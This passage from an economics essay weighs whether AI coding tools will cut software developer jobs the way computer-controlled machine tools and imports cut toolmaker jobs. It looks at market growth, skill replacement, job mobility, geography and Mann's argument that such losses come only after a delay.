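Growth on that scale can make up for a lot of lost work. Suppose foreign suppliers raise their share of a market from 10% to 30%. Domestic producers' share drops from 90% to 70%, so they lose 22% of their work. If the whole market grows by 9.3% a year and output per worker by 3.9%, domestic employment recovers in about five years. If the market doesn't grow, rising productivity keeps reducing domestic employment.

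Demand for software could level off, as it did for cloth and steel, and developers would then lose most of this protection. Toolmakers' American customers were already cutting back, but there is little sign yet that software buyers are.

### Whether the new tool replaces the skill

Computer-controlled machine tools took over machinists' skilled handwork, and AI coding tools take over much of the writing of code. Narayanan and Kapoor think developers are safer than this parallel suggests, because people still have to decide what to build and deliver a reliable product. AI does leave developers with more to do than a computer-controlled lathe left its operator. But the metal trades also kept some highly skilled work, such as programming the machines, and there wasn't enough of it to employ everyone.

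In both cases, the early losses seem to have fallen mainly on people with less education or experience. The two technologies may differ more in future. An automatic lathe doesn't become able to design the parts it cuts, but within a few years AI models have moved from completing lines of code to carrying out whole tasks. If they also become good at deciding and checking, developers will be in a worse position than toolmakers were.

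### Whether workers can move to other jobs and places

Developers' skills are less tied to one industry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics says that a computer science degree makes it easy to learn new programming languages, and that programmers can move up to become developers or systems analysts. About 31% of programmers work in computer systems design, and the rest are spread across manufacturing, finance and many other industries. A developer can apply to a hospital if banks stop hiring, but a toolmaker whose local factories close has fewer employers to apply to, because toolmaking skills are used mainly in mass production.

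That variety protects developers well against trouble in one industry, but much less against AI, which affects coding in every industry at once and many of the related jobs too. Systems analysts, for example, scored 93 on Blinder's offshoring scale and also do much of their work at a computer. A developer's skills are more portable than a toolmaker's, but the employers who could use them may all be cutting back at the same time.

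Geography also favours developers, at least at the state level, because computer and mathematical jobs make up close to the national average share of employment in big states such as California, Texas and New York. The Bureau of Labor Statistics found in May 2023 that these jobs were 4.2% of all jobs in California, 1.24 times the national share. The ratio was 1.06 in Texas and 0.93 in New York.

State averages obscure how much more damage a slump in software would do in places like Silicon Valley. Ozimek notes that the best jobs often require living in one of a few expensive cities. But such cities usually have many other employers, and developers can often work remotely. Displaced developers should therefore usually have better options than toolmakers, who had to be near a workshop, or workers in the areas hit hardest by Chinese imports, which had few other jobs.

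### The argument from delay

A pessimist can accept all of this and still reply that it is too early to tell. Mann made a version of this argument in June 2023 in *AI Isn't Coming for Tech Jobs—Yet*. American manufacturing jobs began to fall in 1989, but the losses didn't speed up until almost a decade after companies had begun outsourcing. Cash machines spread in the late 1970s, but the number of bank tellers didn't peak until 2007, and it had fallen 40% by the time Mann wrote. Toolmaking also fits this pattern, since tool and die shops were still adding jobs in 1998, more than 20 years after computer-controlled tools became affordable.

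Mann attributes the delay to the time people take to adopt a tool and the time companies then take to reorganise around it. Mann guessed that AI would eventually cut developer jobs by 15%, before counting any new demand. By 2025, Mann expected 55% of developers to be using AI for most of their work, and companies to be 35% of the way through reorganising. The loss by then would be only 15% × 0.55 × 0.35, or about 3%. After adding growth from other causes, Mann forecast a 5.5% rise in American computer jobs between 2023 and 2025. On this view, employment should rise soon after the technology arrives, even if large losses come later.

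(Mann also assumed that AI would make developers 25% more productive, because it cut coding time by 55% and coding took up 45% of their time. Strictly, that is a saving in time, so the gain would be 33%.)

A few years without large losses are weaker evidence that none will come if the delay before they begin could be long. Suppose you start out thinking there is a 50% chance that AI will eventually cause large losses. If those losses were equally likely to begin in any of the next 20 years, four years without them should lower your estimate only to 44%. If they were equally likely to begin in any of the next five years, four years without them should lower it to 17%.

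Nobody knows in advance how long the delay will be. In Mann's examples it ranges from about ten years to nearly thirty, and textile jobs grew for more than a century under automation before they declined. A forecaster who can choose any delay can explain away any good news. The examples are also a biased sample, because Mann picked jobs that eventually shrank. Many of the occupations on Blinder's list faced a new threat and did not shrink.

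The later losses may not have been delayed effects of the original technology. The number of bank tellers fell as customers moved to online banking, and tool and die shops declined as imports from China surged. Both developments came after the original technology, so the calm years before them may have been evidence that it was fairly harmless.

Employers can also cut jobs before AI is able to do the work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a Harvard Business Review survey of more than 1,000 executives, in which 21% said they had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI and only 2% because of AI they had already put to use. Executives may be using AI as an excuse, since almost no company in New York has ticked the AI box on the official mass-layoff notice. But if some are telling the truth, job losses can come before the technology works instead of a decade after. Such early cuts may partly explain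 the slowdown in coder employment since 2022, in which case the last few years haven't been calm.

The argument from delay is strongest when it gives a reason for the delay and a rough date for its end, as Mann's does. Mann assumed that companies take about four years to reorganise, which is how long the average computer worker stays with an employer. If those four years began in mid-2023, most of the effect of the early tools should be visible by 2027. Coding agents spread only in 2025, so their full effect might not appear until about 2029.
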